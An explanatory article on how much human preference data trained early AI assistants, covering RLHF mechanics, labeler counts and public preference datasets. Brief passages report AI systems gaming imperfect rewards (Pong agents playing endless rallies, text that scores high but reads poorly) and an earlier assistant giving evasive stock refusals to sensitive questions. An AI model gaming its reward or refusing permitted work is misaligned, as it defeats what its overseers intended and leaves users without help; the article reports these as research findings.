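# How Much Human Preference Data Trained the First AI Assistants, and How Much of Their Behavior It Determined

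## How human judgments are used to train an assistant

An AI assistant is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer requests instead of just continuing text. The first widely used assistants, from about 2022 to 2024, learned to do this partly from people who read two or more answers to the same prompt and marked which was better. One of the earliest was InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI made its default model for customers in January 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors labeled InstructGPT's data, which included rankings of answers to some 33,000 prompts. The largest version has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, or about five million for each prompt whose answers were ranked.

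How much the rankings mattered depends heavily on how training uses each judgment, so the counts alone are not enough to judge it.

### One prompt, stage by stage

In one prompt, an OpenAI labeler defined serendipity as events developing by happy chance and asked for a sentence using the word.

GPT-3, the model underneath InstructGPT, is a base model. It has had only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a huge amount of text. GPT-3 produced three new but inaccurate definitions of serendipity, repeated the instruction after each one, and never wrote the sentence. The output resembled a vocabulary worksheet, which is a reasonable guess about what comes next on a web page. Much stronger base models do similar things. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B,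 a base model, and to Tülu 3 405B, a model with assistant training. Both models gave the correct name, George W. Bush. The base model then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia, while Tülu 3 added the dates in office and stopped.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A labeler writes an answer for the model to imitate, called a demonstration. In this example, the labeler wrote, "Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was a fortunate stroke of serendipity." Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive word of that answer, as in pretraining but on a much narrower kind of text. OpenAI made 16 passes through the demonstrations for the SFT models that it tested on their own, and two for those that it trained further in later stages. After one pass, the models were getting worse at predicting demonstrations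 they had not seen, but human raters judged that further passes improved their answers.

Now the model can answer, and because it picks each word partly at random, it can answer the same prompt in many ways. Suppose it produces these two:

- A: "By pure serendipity, the stranger on my delayed train turned out to be hiring."
- B: "Serendipity is a word for when something lucky happens."

A labeler prefers A because B defines the word again instead of using it. This comparison records only that A beat B. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives shown. Some developers also asked labelers to rate how strongly they preferred an answer, then reduced the rating to a win or loss before training on it.

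People cannot read every answer generated during the rest of training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the labelers' choices. OpenAI took a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters and replaced the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single number, the score r. The reward model therefore starts with what pretraining taught it about language, and only has to learn from the comparisons which of the differences it can already detect matter to people.

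A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores to choices. It assumes that each answer has some positive strength, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Lambert shows that writing each strength as e raised to the power r turns this into

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is 73%. A difference of 3 would make it 95%, and equal scores would make it 50%. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. In training, the penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the labeler's choice. In the first example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeler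 chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty, which brings the scores into line with the labels.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The SFT model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the SFT model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI repeated this for 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts. No person judged any of those answers as part of the training, so the labelers could influence this stage only through the reward model. On the serendipity prompt, the finished InstructGPT restated the definition and then gave an example about a woman named Lori, who moves to a new city and finds a marketing job by chance. Its answer used the word but was several times as long as the human demonstration.

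During reinforcement learning, developers also subtract a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the new model's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. They do this because the reward model only approximates human judgments, and training on its scores alone can produce poor text that gets high scores.

Lambert derives the model that best balances score against penalty. Its probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so that the total is one. In theory, the scores therefore only reweight answers that the starting model could already have given, but the reweighting can be extreme. OpenAI set β at 0.02, so a one-point advantage in score multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. A run of 256,000 answers presumably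 gets nowhere near this optimum, since it can only reinforce answers that the model happens to produce. What the model samples, and when the developers stop training, may therefore limit the change at least as much as the penalty does. The penalty still mattered in practice, as Ouyang and colleagues got poor results with β at 0 and also with β at 2.

The comparisons, the reward model and the reinforcement learning together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. By 2026 it was one part of a longer training process that also included reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The assistants of 2022 to 2024 are simpler cases because fewer influences besides human labels shaped their behavior.

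### What counts as human data

Developers and commentators use "human data" for several different things.

| Kind | What a person does | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Writes a request, as a labeler or a customer | Nothing alone; it sets which situations the other data cover |
| Demonstration | Writes an answer to a prompt | The SFT model, by imitation |
| Ranking | Puts several answers to one prompt in order | The reward model, after a split into comparisons |
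| Comparison | Picks the better of two answers | The reward model |
| Prompt for reinforcement learning | Writes a request; nobody judges the answers | The assistant, through the reward model's scores |

InstructGPT's training used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for rankings and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Adding these numbers together would not give a meaningful total.

Rankings are the hardest judgments to count. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, less any ties, which OpenAI dropped. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers are not separate judgments, because the eight choices between neighboring answers determine the other 28. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together and treated each as independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it began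 to memorize its training pairs and got worse at judging new ones. They solved the problem by processing all of a prompt's pairs together.

Labels also reflect more than the labelers' own preferences. OpenAI's researchers screened the labelers, wrote their instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but to do the reverse in the final evaluations. Customers also influenced the labels, since most of the prompts whose responses were ranked came from them. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) names labelers, researchers and customers as influences on the model's behavior.

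### Bits and the entropy of a choice

Some comparisons are more informative than others, but a plain count treats them all equally. If B were gibberish, anyone could have predicted the labeler's choice, and recording it would add almost nothing.

The standard unit here is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one outcome has probability p and the other 1 − p, the average information is the entropy of the choice:

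H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A 50/50 choice has an entropy of 1 bit, while a 90/10 choice has 0.47 bits. The 90/10 figure is lower because the unlikely outcome carries 3.3 bits but happens only one time in ten, and the likely outcome carries 0.15 bits. A good enough code could store a thousand 90/10 choices in about 470 bits.

A single comparison without ties can therefore carry at most one bit on average. In the example above, where the reward model gives A a 73% chance, the label carries about 0.84 bits if that prediction is well calibrated. The label reveals at most that much about the answers, because entropy also includes noise. If a labeler chooses by tossing a coin, each label carries a full bit but gives no information about A or B.

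### What it means for labels to determine a behavior

The labels, meaning rankings and comparisons, determine a behavior to the extent that different labels would have changed it with all else fixed. The factors held fixed include the demonstrations, the base model, the prompts, the design of the reward model, the value of β and the length of training.

The labels plausibly determined how much InstructGPT hedged. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility (candor about uncertainty). If they are right, labelers who preferred blunt answers would have produced a blunter assistant.

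Some features of an answer can depend on the human rankings while others do not. InstructGPT wrote a story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, although about 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English. No plausible change in the rankings would have affected whether it could write French. The rankings may well have affected whether it wrote the story, since GPT-3 responded to the same request with more story prompts.

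The definition requires a range of alternative labels. Reversing every choice, so that the worse answer always won, would probably ruin the assistant, but this would show only that the labels affected training. Substituting choices that other sensible people might have made is more informative. Dropping the comparisons altogether is a different experiment, because it removes a whole stage of training along with the labels.

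A behavior can depend heavily on both the labels and the base model, as the area of a rectangle depends on both of its sides, so the contributions of different causes need not add up to a fixed total. Ouyang and colleagues trace the final behavior to the base model and the text it learned from, the fine-tuning data, and the training method, and they say that human feedback determined it "in part". Turning that into a percentage would be a mistake without first specifying what is varying.

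A small preference dataset limits how many independent choices between behaviors the labels could have determined, but not how much those choices changed the model's behavior. One bit is enough to choose between two complex behaviors, such as answering in French or in English, if the model learned both in pretraining. Thousands of labels, on the other hand, might change nothing if they only favor what the SFT model would have done anyway.

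OpenAI suggested that its fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. SFT and reinforcement learning for the largest model took about 65 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.8% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. The RLHF Book, a later text by Lambert, similarly says that base models "determine the vast majority of the potential of a final model". Both claims are about what a model can do. Human labels could add almost nothing to a model's abilities and still determine much of how the assistant responds to questions.

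Holding all else fixed is difficult. OpenAI chose among candidate SFT models by their reward-model scores, so the rankings had already had some influence on the models it used as a baseline without preference training. People outside the companies can seldom run the test because industrial RLHF is closed, and Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes the link from preference data to behavior as largely unaudited.

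## How many judgments OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported

Researchers had been training reward models on human comparisons for more than four years when OpenAI made InstructGPT its default model. The first projects needed hundreds or thousands of judgments for each task. By 2023, Meta had collected about 1.4 million for Llama 2-Chat. The totals are hard to compare because developers counted different things and discarded different judgments before counting.

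### From backflips to summaries

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They made the comparisons themselves in less than an hour, each time choosing the better of two clips one or two seconds long. They trained a reward model on these choices, and it scored the rest of the robot's practice. In a racing game, a program learned to drive alongside other cars from about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the programs did.

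A few hundred judgments can therefore be enough to specify a complicated behavior, even one that nobody knows how to write as a formula. The robot's controller learned the backflip without pretraining, but it had to learn only one trick in one simple environment, while an assistant gets requests about almost anything. Some narrow tasks were much harder to teach than the backflip. With 5,500 comparisons from contractors, a program still could not beat the first level of the Atari game Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

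Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They used 5,000 judgments to teach it a writing style, such as cheerful or vividly descriptive, and 60,000 to teach it to summarize. In each judgment, a labeler picked the best of four texts. Each choice implies three comparisons, one between the winner and each of the other texts, so 60,000 choices imply 180,000 comparisons. But 5% of the questions went to five labelers each, so the 60,000 choices would cover only about 50,000 different questions.

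For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries to train models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. Reading a Reddit post and two summaries of it takes much longer than watching two clips. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the training set, and even 2,000 hours would be almost two minutes per comparison, while the backflip comparisons took about four seconds each. In the 2019 project, labelers had rewarded summaries that the researchers themselves thought were fairly poor, so Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers and monitored their judgments throughout.

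### Why InstructGPT has no single total

InstructGPT's labelers judged answers to many kinds of request, and ranked several at once to save time. Ouyang and colleagues report 12,725 training prompts with demonstrations, 33,207 with ranked answers, and 31,144 for reinforcement learning. They don't report the total number of comparisons, which depends heavily on how many answers labelers ranked for each prompt (four to nine).

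| If labelers had always ranked | Pairs per prompt | Pairs over 33,207 prompts | Choices between neighbors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 answers | 6 | 199,242 | 99,621 |
| 6 answers | 15 | 498,105 | 166,035 |
| 9 answers | 36 | 1,195,452 | 265,656 |

The number of pairs is between about 199,000 and 1.2 million, minus any ties. Ouyang and colleagues say only that it is an order of magnitude larger than the number of prompts, which suggests a few hundred thousand. An exact count would require knowing how many answers labelers ranked for each prompt and how often they declared a tie.

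An exact total would not be very useful, because the pairs from one ranking are not separate judgments. The number of prompts corresponds to the number of separate labeling tasks, and the last column of the table gives a stricter count of pairs.

Labelers also ranked answers to another 17,887 prompts, which OpenAI used to test the reward model, not to train it. Split equally among about 40 contractors, the two sets would come to almost 1,300 rankings per person. The same contractors also wrote the demonstrations and did most of the final evaluations.

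People did less separate writing than the number of demonstrations suggests. Early in the project, OpenAI asked labelers to write an instruction together with several examples of it, then built multiple training items from that instruction by sampling different sets of examples. The answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens (words or parts of words) for prompts that contractors wrote and 88 for customers' prompts. The answers in all the demonstrations, including those kept for validation, total only about 620,000 tokens, roughly the length of a very long novel.

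Customers wrote only 1,430 of the 12,725 prompts for demonstrations, but they wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts whose answers labelers ranked. They averaged 5.35 prompts each, so about 5,000 customers contributed to the ranked set. Almost half of the customers' requests asked the model to generate text such as a story or an advertisement, and about an eighth were open questions.

Contractors tagged about 1.1% of InstructGPT's ranked prompts as requests for a moral judgment. They didn't tag every prompt for every feature, but if that share holds for the whole set, about 365 prompts were such requests. The rankings therefore contained little direct evidence about how an assistant should handle moral questions. InstructGPT's behavior on most such questions must have come from generalization or from other parts of its training.

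### Anthropic's comparisons came from conversations

Anthropic collected its data in live chats. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an interface in which a crowdworker wrote a message, picked one of two answers and continued the conversation from it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

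Workers did one of two tasks. In the first, they asked the model for help and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the second, known as red-teaming, they tried to provoke it into harmful behavior and picked the *more harmful* answer. Anthropic collected the comparisons in three batches, using better models as the project went on.

| Batch | What produced the answers | Helpfulness | Red-teaming |
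|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A 52-billion-parameter model with minimal assistant training | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with an early reward model choosing the best of (usually) 16 answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A series of RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 118,000 | 44,000 |

That makes about 162,000 comparisons, from perhaps 40,000 conversations. The choices within a conversation share a person and a topic, so they are not fully independent, but none can be deduced from the others, whereas most of InstructGPT's pairs can. Meta later counted 122,387 helpfulness and 43,966 harmlessness comparisons in the data Anthropic released, close to Anthropic's own figures.

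Workers made more comparisons than the total includes, because they rated how strongly they preferred an answer and Anthropic dropped every comparison with the weakest rating. Most of the experiments used only the first two batches, which held 140,000 comparisons, because the third was still coming in. Bai and colleagues normally set aside 5% of those 140,000 for testing.

When Anthropic first chose which workers to keep, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the comparisons. That figure covers only this early stage, and Anthropic also hired workers through a second platform, Upwork. It selected workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and didn't check whether they agreed with anyone else about which answers were better. It also mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, although it did tell them that lying isn't helpful. OpenAI, by contrast,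 had given its labelers detailed instructions, so Anthropic's labels probably reflect the tastes of individual workers more than OpenAI's do.

Anthropic's assistants had no supervised training on human demonstrations. Before RLHF, their only assistant training was context distillation, which teaches a model to answer as if it had just read a prompt containing sample conversations with a good assistant. In one respect, this makes them a cleaner test of what comparisons can do than InstructGPT, which had first been trained on thousands of answers written by its labelers. But Anthropic had already trained the reward model to rank text, in a stage Bai and colleagues call preference model pretraining, before training it on its workers' 162,000 comparisons.

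### Why Meta stopped buying demonstrations

For Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023 with up to 70 billion parameters, Meta started with public collections of example answers. It found many of them too uniform or too low in quality, set aside millions of examples, and got notably better results from a much smaller number written by its vendors' annotators, which it stopped collecting at 27,540.

Meta's researchers compared human-written answers with the SFT model's answers on 180 examples and found that the model's were often competitive. If a model already writes about as well as the people it imitates, more of their writing is unlikely to improve it much. Partly because of this result, Meta decided to put more of its annotation effort into preference comparisons.

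The researchers also favored comparisons for more general reasons. Annotators vary a lot in how well they write, and a model trained to imitate all of them learns from their bad answers as well as their good ones. Imitation is also limited by the skill of the best writers, but people can often recognize a better answer than they could write. Many of the researchers at first preferred demonstrations, because a written answer contains much more information than a choice, but they came to see reinforcement learning as highly effective for the money and time it took. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly expected comparisons to work better than demonstrations for tasks where a good demonstration takes great skill or a lot of time.

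None of this shows that an hour spent comparing answers is worth more than an hour spent writing them. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations to test against their comparisons, so they left that experiment to others. Meta's check of 180 examples suggests that, for one model, additional demonstrations had diminishing returns after about 27,000.

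### Fourteen weeks of comparisons

Meta then collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 and the last had 249,356, more than Anthropic's whole dataset. It collected more than half of the total in the last four weeks, as it added annotators and they got faster with practice.

Meta's annotators each wrote a prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model, and chose one. They then graded the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Anthropic had thrown out its weakest preferences but Meta kept its own, which is one reason the two companies' totals aren't directly comparable. Meta also used the grades to train the reward model, adding a margin to the penalty so that the two answers' scores had to differ by more when the annotator had a strong preference.

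As Llama 2-Chat improved, annotators graded a growing share of comparisons "negligibly better/unsure" because both answers were often good. The largest batches therefore had the most close calls, so useful information probably grew more slowly than the number of comparisons.

For prompts about safety, Meta also recorded whether each answer was safe, and excluded every case in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. If some annotators thought a risky but useful answer was better than a refusal, the reward model was not trained on those preferences.

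Meta also reported a larger total of 2,919,326 comparisons, which includes seven datasets from outside the company as well as the human feedback Meta collected itself. One of the outside datasets, from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, has more than a million comparisons, and another is synthetic. Meta trained its two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, on different mixtures of this data rather than on the whole pool. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's own helpfulness comparisons plus an equal amount of other data, sampled from Meta's safety comparisons and the outside datasets.

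Counts of the same data can also differ between papers. Meta lists 176,625 comparisons for OpenAI's summarization dataset, while Stiennon and colleagues reported 64,832. The larger number probably includes comparisons that OpenAI collected to evaluate its models and released along with the training data.

### Why old comparisons were not enough

Meta collected its 1.4 million comparisons in stages because a reward model is reliable only on the kinds of answer it was trained on, and reinforcement learning keeps changing the chat model's answers.

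Christiano and colleagues saw this problem in the video game Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. Comparisons made later in training would have included clips of those rallies, so people could have marked them down.

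Whether a language model needs new human judgments during training depends on the task. Ziegler and colleagues trained some models only on judgments of the original model's text, and others on judgments collected throughout training. Labelers preferred the summaries from the model with newer judgments 71% of the time, but the two approaches worked about equally well for writing style. Cheerful writing is presumably easy to recognize whichever model wrote it, while a summarizer can develop new kinds of mistakes as it trains.

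Anthropic's early data contained few very good answers. Its reward models were less accurate when both answers scored highly, and an assistant produces more such pairs as it improves. Anthropic filled that gap by having people talk to its latest models. Meta similarly found that a reward model's accuracy could fall quickly on answers from a newer version of Llama 2-Chat, so it gathered comparisons of answers from the latest versions before each new round of training. InstructGPT relied much less on updated data, since most of its rankings were of answers from SFT models and only some were of answers from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

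Meta's total combines judgments about successive models, and the early ones concern answers that the finished assistant would seldom give. But those early judgments can also have a disproportionate effect, because they helped train the models that produced the answers later annotators chose between.

### What Meta disclosed after Llama 2

In April 2024, Meta released Llama 3 with a model card, a short document describing the model, which lists "over 10M human-annotated examples" as fine-tuning data, plus public instruction datasets. This is the largest count of human-annotated data that any of these developers gave, but it is also the hardest to interpret, because the card does not define an example or divide the total into demonstrations, comparisons and other kinds of annotation. In its statistics for Llama 2, Meta had used "example" to mean a prompt with one answer, so each comparison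 contained two examples. If Meta counted the same way for Llama 3, ten million examples could amount to five million comparisons, or far fewer if many of the examples were demonstrations.

Three months later, the training-data summary in the model card for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* listed over 25 million synthetic (model-generated) examples and gave no number for human annotation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report for that generation, describes human annotators still comparing answers from two different models, in a process similar to the one for Llama 2. Each training cycle used new human preferences together with synthetic answers from the latest models.

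Two details in the report make a simple count of comparisons less meaningful than it was for Llama 2. First, some comparisons include an edited answer, ranked above both the chosen and rejected ones. The edited answer is partly a demonstration, because the model can learn from its wording as well as its ranking. Second, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available at the time, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. A single total would therefore overstate how many comparisons trained the final assistant directly.

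The table below lists the reported numbers. The last column mixes different units, so a twofold or threefold difference between rows means little.

| Project | Year | Largest model (parameters) | Labelers | Demonstrations | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backflipping robot, Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | Not a language model | The researchers | None | 900 comparisons |
| GPT-2 summaries, Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | 774 million | Contractors from Scale AI | Not used for the main result | 60,000 choices of the best of four |
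| Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | 6.7 billion | Freelancers and staff of labeling services | About 117,000 summaries already on Reddit | 64,832 comparisons |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 2022 | 175 billion | About 40 | 12,725 | 33,207 rankings, or about 199,000 to 1.2 million dependent pairs |
| Anthropic's early assistants | 2022 | 52 billion | Roughly 20 supplied about 80% of the data at an early stage | None | About 162,000 comparisons |
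| Meta, Llama 2-Chat | 2023 | 70 billion | Annotators from outside vendors | 27,540 | 1,418,091 comparisons |
| Meta, Llama 3 | April 2024 | 70 billion | No number in the model card | Not counted separately | Over 10 million human-annotated examples of all kinds |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 405 billion | No number in the model card | No human count in the model card | No human count in the model card |

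## Open preference datasets and labels made by models

OpenAI and Meta never released the comparisons that trained InstructGPT and Llama 2-Chat, so outsiders mostly study preference training with public datasets. Some of these are far larger than anything OpenAI used in 2022, but their creators use the word "preference" loosely. It can mean a paid labeler's choice between two model answers, a difference in votes between two Reddit comments, or, often since 2023, a score from another model.

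### Who judged what

The public data closest to what trained the first assistants comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI released the comparisons from its 2020 summarization project, and later a set from WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web to answer questions. Anthropic released its comparisons as HH-RLHF, where HH stands for "helpful and harmless". In all three datasets, people judged answers that mostly came from models.

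For Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), people wrote the answers too. Reddit users voted on each other's replies, and researchers inferred from the votes which of two replies people preferred. The original dataset has 385,000 of these preferences. An extended version, *SHP-2*, adds StackExchange and has 4.8 million, on 129 subjects from cooking to legal advice. Researchers can gather votes in the millions, and a 2025 project called WorldPM used 15 million pairs from public forums. But votes also depend on when a reply appeared and how many people saw it.

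Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, note that OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, also collected preferences between human-written answers. Such preferences may be a poor guide to an assistant's answers, since two Reddit replies seldom differ in the way two drafts from the same assistant do. Datasets of model answers also vary in how much the paired answers differ. Shen and colleagues found that the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair tend to be much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, a later dataset that drew its answers from many different models.

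Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024, though its public releases are smaller. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on each of almost 40 public datasets, including Arena releases of about 55,000 and 100,000 votes. The model trained on the larger release predicted other Arena votes best, with 69.4% correct, but averaged only 61.7 over seven benchmarks. The model trained on the best dataset averaged 69.4, and one trained on all the datasets combined averaged 68.9. Preference data from one group of judges is evidently not a general substitute for data from another, and adding more groups doesn't reliably help.

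Some newer projects record more about the judges or about each judgment. PRISM (2024) collected about 8,000 conversations from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and Meta's Community Alignment dataset (2025) has almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. MultiPref has four judgments for each of 10,461 pairs of answers, or 41,844 judgments on at most 10,461 different questions. The repetition shows where annotators disagree. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement between annotators as a rough measure of how strong a preference is.

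In NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, annotators rate each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity instead of simply choosing between answers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) argues that a reward model trained to predict all five ratings is better at distinguishing real helpfulness from length.

| Dataset | Size | Judges | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
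| OpenAI summaries | 64,832 comparisons in the original paper | Trained labelers | Mostly models |
| OpenAI WebGPT | About 19,600 comparisons | Paid labelers | A version of GPT-3 with web search |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | About 166,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's models |
| SHP | 385,000 preferences | Reddit voters | Reddit users |
| SHP-2 | 4.8 million preferences | Reddit and StackExchange voters | Users of those sites |
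| OpenAssistant | About 18,000 comparisons | Volunteers | Volunteers |
| Chatbot Arena | About 240,000 votes by January 2024 | Visitors to the site | Many companies' models |
| PRISM | About 8,000 conversations | 1,500 people in 75 countries | 21 models |
| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs, four judgments each | Crowdworkers and experts | Models |
| HelpSteer2 | About 10,000 preference items | Paid annotators | Models |
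| HelpSteer3 | Over 40,000 preference items | Paid annotators | Models |
| Community Alignment | Almost 200,000 comparisons | People in five countries | Models |

### Why one dataset has several sizes

In its Llama 2 paper, Meta listed the public datasets it had used. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) included a similar list a few months later, and the two lists differ on every dataset they share.

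| Dataset | Earlier count | Meta | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | About 118,000 | 122,387 | 118,263 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | About 44,000 | 43,966 | Not listed |
| OpenAI summaries | 64,832 | 176,625 | 92,858 |
| OpenAI WebGPT | About 16,000 for training | 13,333 | 19,578 |
| SHP | 385,000 | 74,882 | Not listed |

Neither list includes an explanation for the differences, but most have plausible causes. Meta's numbers for the summaries and for Anthropic's helpfulness data may include comparisons meant for testing. Cui and colleagues probably counted only one portion of the summaries. Meta may have dropped ties from WebGPT, since a reward model can't learn to pick a winner from them. Meta's number for SHP is about a fifth of the full dataset, so Meta must have used a sample or a filtered version.

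The unit of counting also varies. Cui and colleagues list 38,925 "conversations" for WebGPT but 19,578 pairs, because they usually count a prompt with one answer as a conversation, and each pair has two answers. UltraFeedback has 63,967 instructions with four answers to each, or 255,864 answers. GPT-4 scored each answer on four qualities, which gives over a million scores. Four answers form six pairs, so there could have been about 384,000 pairs, but the dataset has 340,025, presumably because the rest were ties. Depending on the unit, a report could correctly give UltraFeedback's size as about 64,000, 256,000, 340,000 or over a million.

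### GPT-4 as the judge

GPT-4, not people, judged the answers in UltraFeedback. Cui and colleagues took instructions from six public datasets and picked four models at random, from a pool of 17, to answer each one. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Its prompt included a written standard for each score, and it had to give a reason for every score.

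These scores predicted human choices fairly well. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback picked the answer people preferred 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human datasets. When Cui and colleagues added three of those datasets to its training, the average rose to 71.0%, but almost all of the improvement was on those three. On the fourth, WebGPT, accuracy was 65.1% without the human labels and 65.2% with them. The human labels seem to have taught the model the tastes of particular groups of judges, but little of general use that it hadn't already learned from GPT-4's scores.

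*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) checked five public preference datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the reward model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. The paper concludes that many pairs are mislabeled. That may be true, but the reward model was also trained on preference data and makes mistakes too. Some of the disputed pairs are probably close calls on which careful people would also disagree.

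### A short list of principles in place of harmlessness labels

Anthropic had replaced some of its human labels with labels made by a model before UltraFeedback existed. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness but no human labels for harmlessness. A model guided by 16 short principles supplied 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

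Anthropic started with an assistant trained only on human comparisons of helpfulness, and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these prompts and a model had written 140,335. The assistant answered each prompt, criticized its answer using a principle picked at random from a list, and rewrote it. It did this four times per prompt. Anthropic then trained a base model to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

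The resulting model wrote a new pair of answers to each prompt. Anthropic gave each pair to a judge model as a multiple-choice question, along with one of the 16 principles and a few worked examples. It recorded the probability the judge assigned to each option rather than just its choice, so the labels distinguished clear cases from close ones. Anthropic then trained a single reward model on these labels and the human helpfulness comparisons, and the rest of the process was ordinary reinforcement learning.

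Crowdworkers then compared the finished assistants in conversation. They judged the new one less harmful, both overall and at a given level of helpfulness, than an assistant trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The older assistant often gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that" to sensitive questions, while the new one almost never did and usually explained its objections.

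A change in Anthropic's instructions to workers confounded this comparison between human and model labels. In the earlier project, Anthropic had asked workers only which answer was more harmful, and their labels probably rewarded evasion. For the new evaluation, it told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The assistant trained on human labels was therefore judged by a standard that its labelers had never applied. To separate the effect of the new instructions from the effect of who made the labels, Anthropic would have needed to collect human labels again under the new instructions.

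The result does show that a few written principles can largely replace tens of thousands of harmlessness labels. After too much reinforcement learning, the assistant trained this way became harsh or added boilerplate to its answers, telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and its behavior seemed to improve, though they judged this informally.

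"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" also notes that the principles contain so few bits of information that each bit deserves careful study. The 182,831 labels contain no further human decisions, because the judge model computed them from the principles, the examples, the prompts and the answers. In that sense, people supplied much less information about harmlessness than the number of labels suggests, and the information they did supply was much easier to read.

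The judge's earlier training is therefore important. In the main version of the experiment, the judge was a base model with no training on human preferences, so its ability to recognize a harmful answer must have come mostly from pretraining. A second version used the helpful assistant as the judge and had it reason step by step before choosing. The resulting assistant was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

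### Twenty thousand human items for Nemotron-4

In 2024, NVIDIA used about 20,000 human-annotated items for all of the assistant training of Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters. Of these, 10,000 were for supervised fine-tuning and 10,000 came from HelpSteer2. NVIDIA reports that models generated over 98% of the data, which implies a total of more than a million items.

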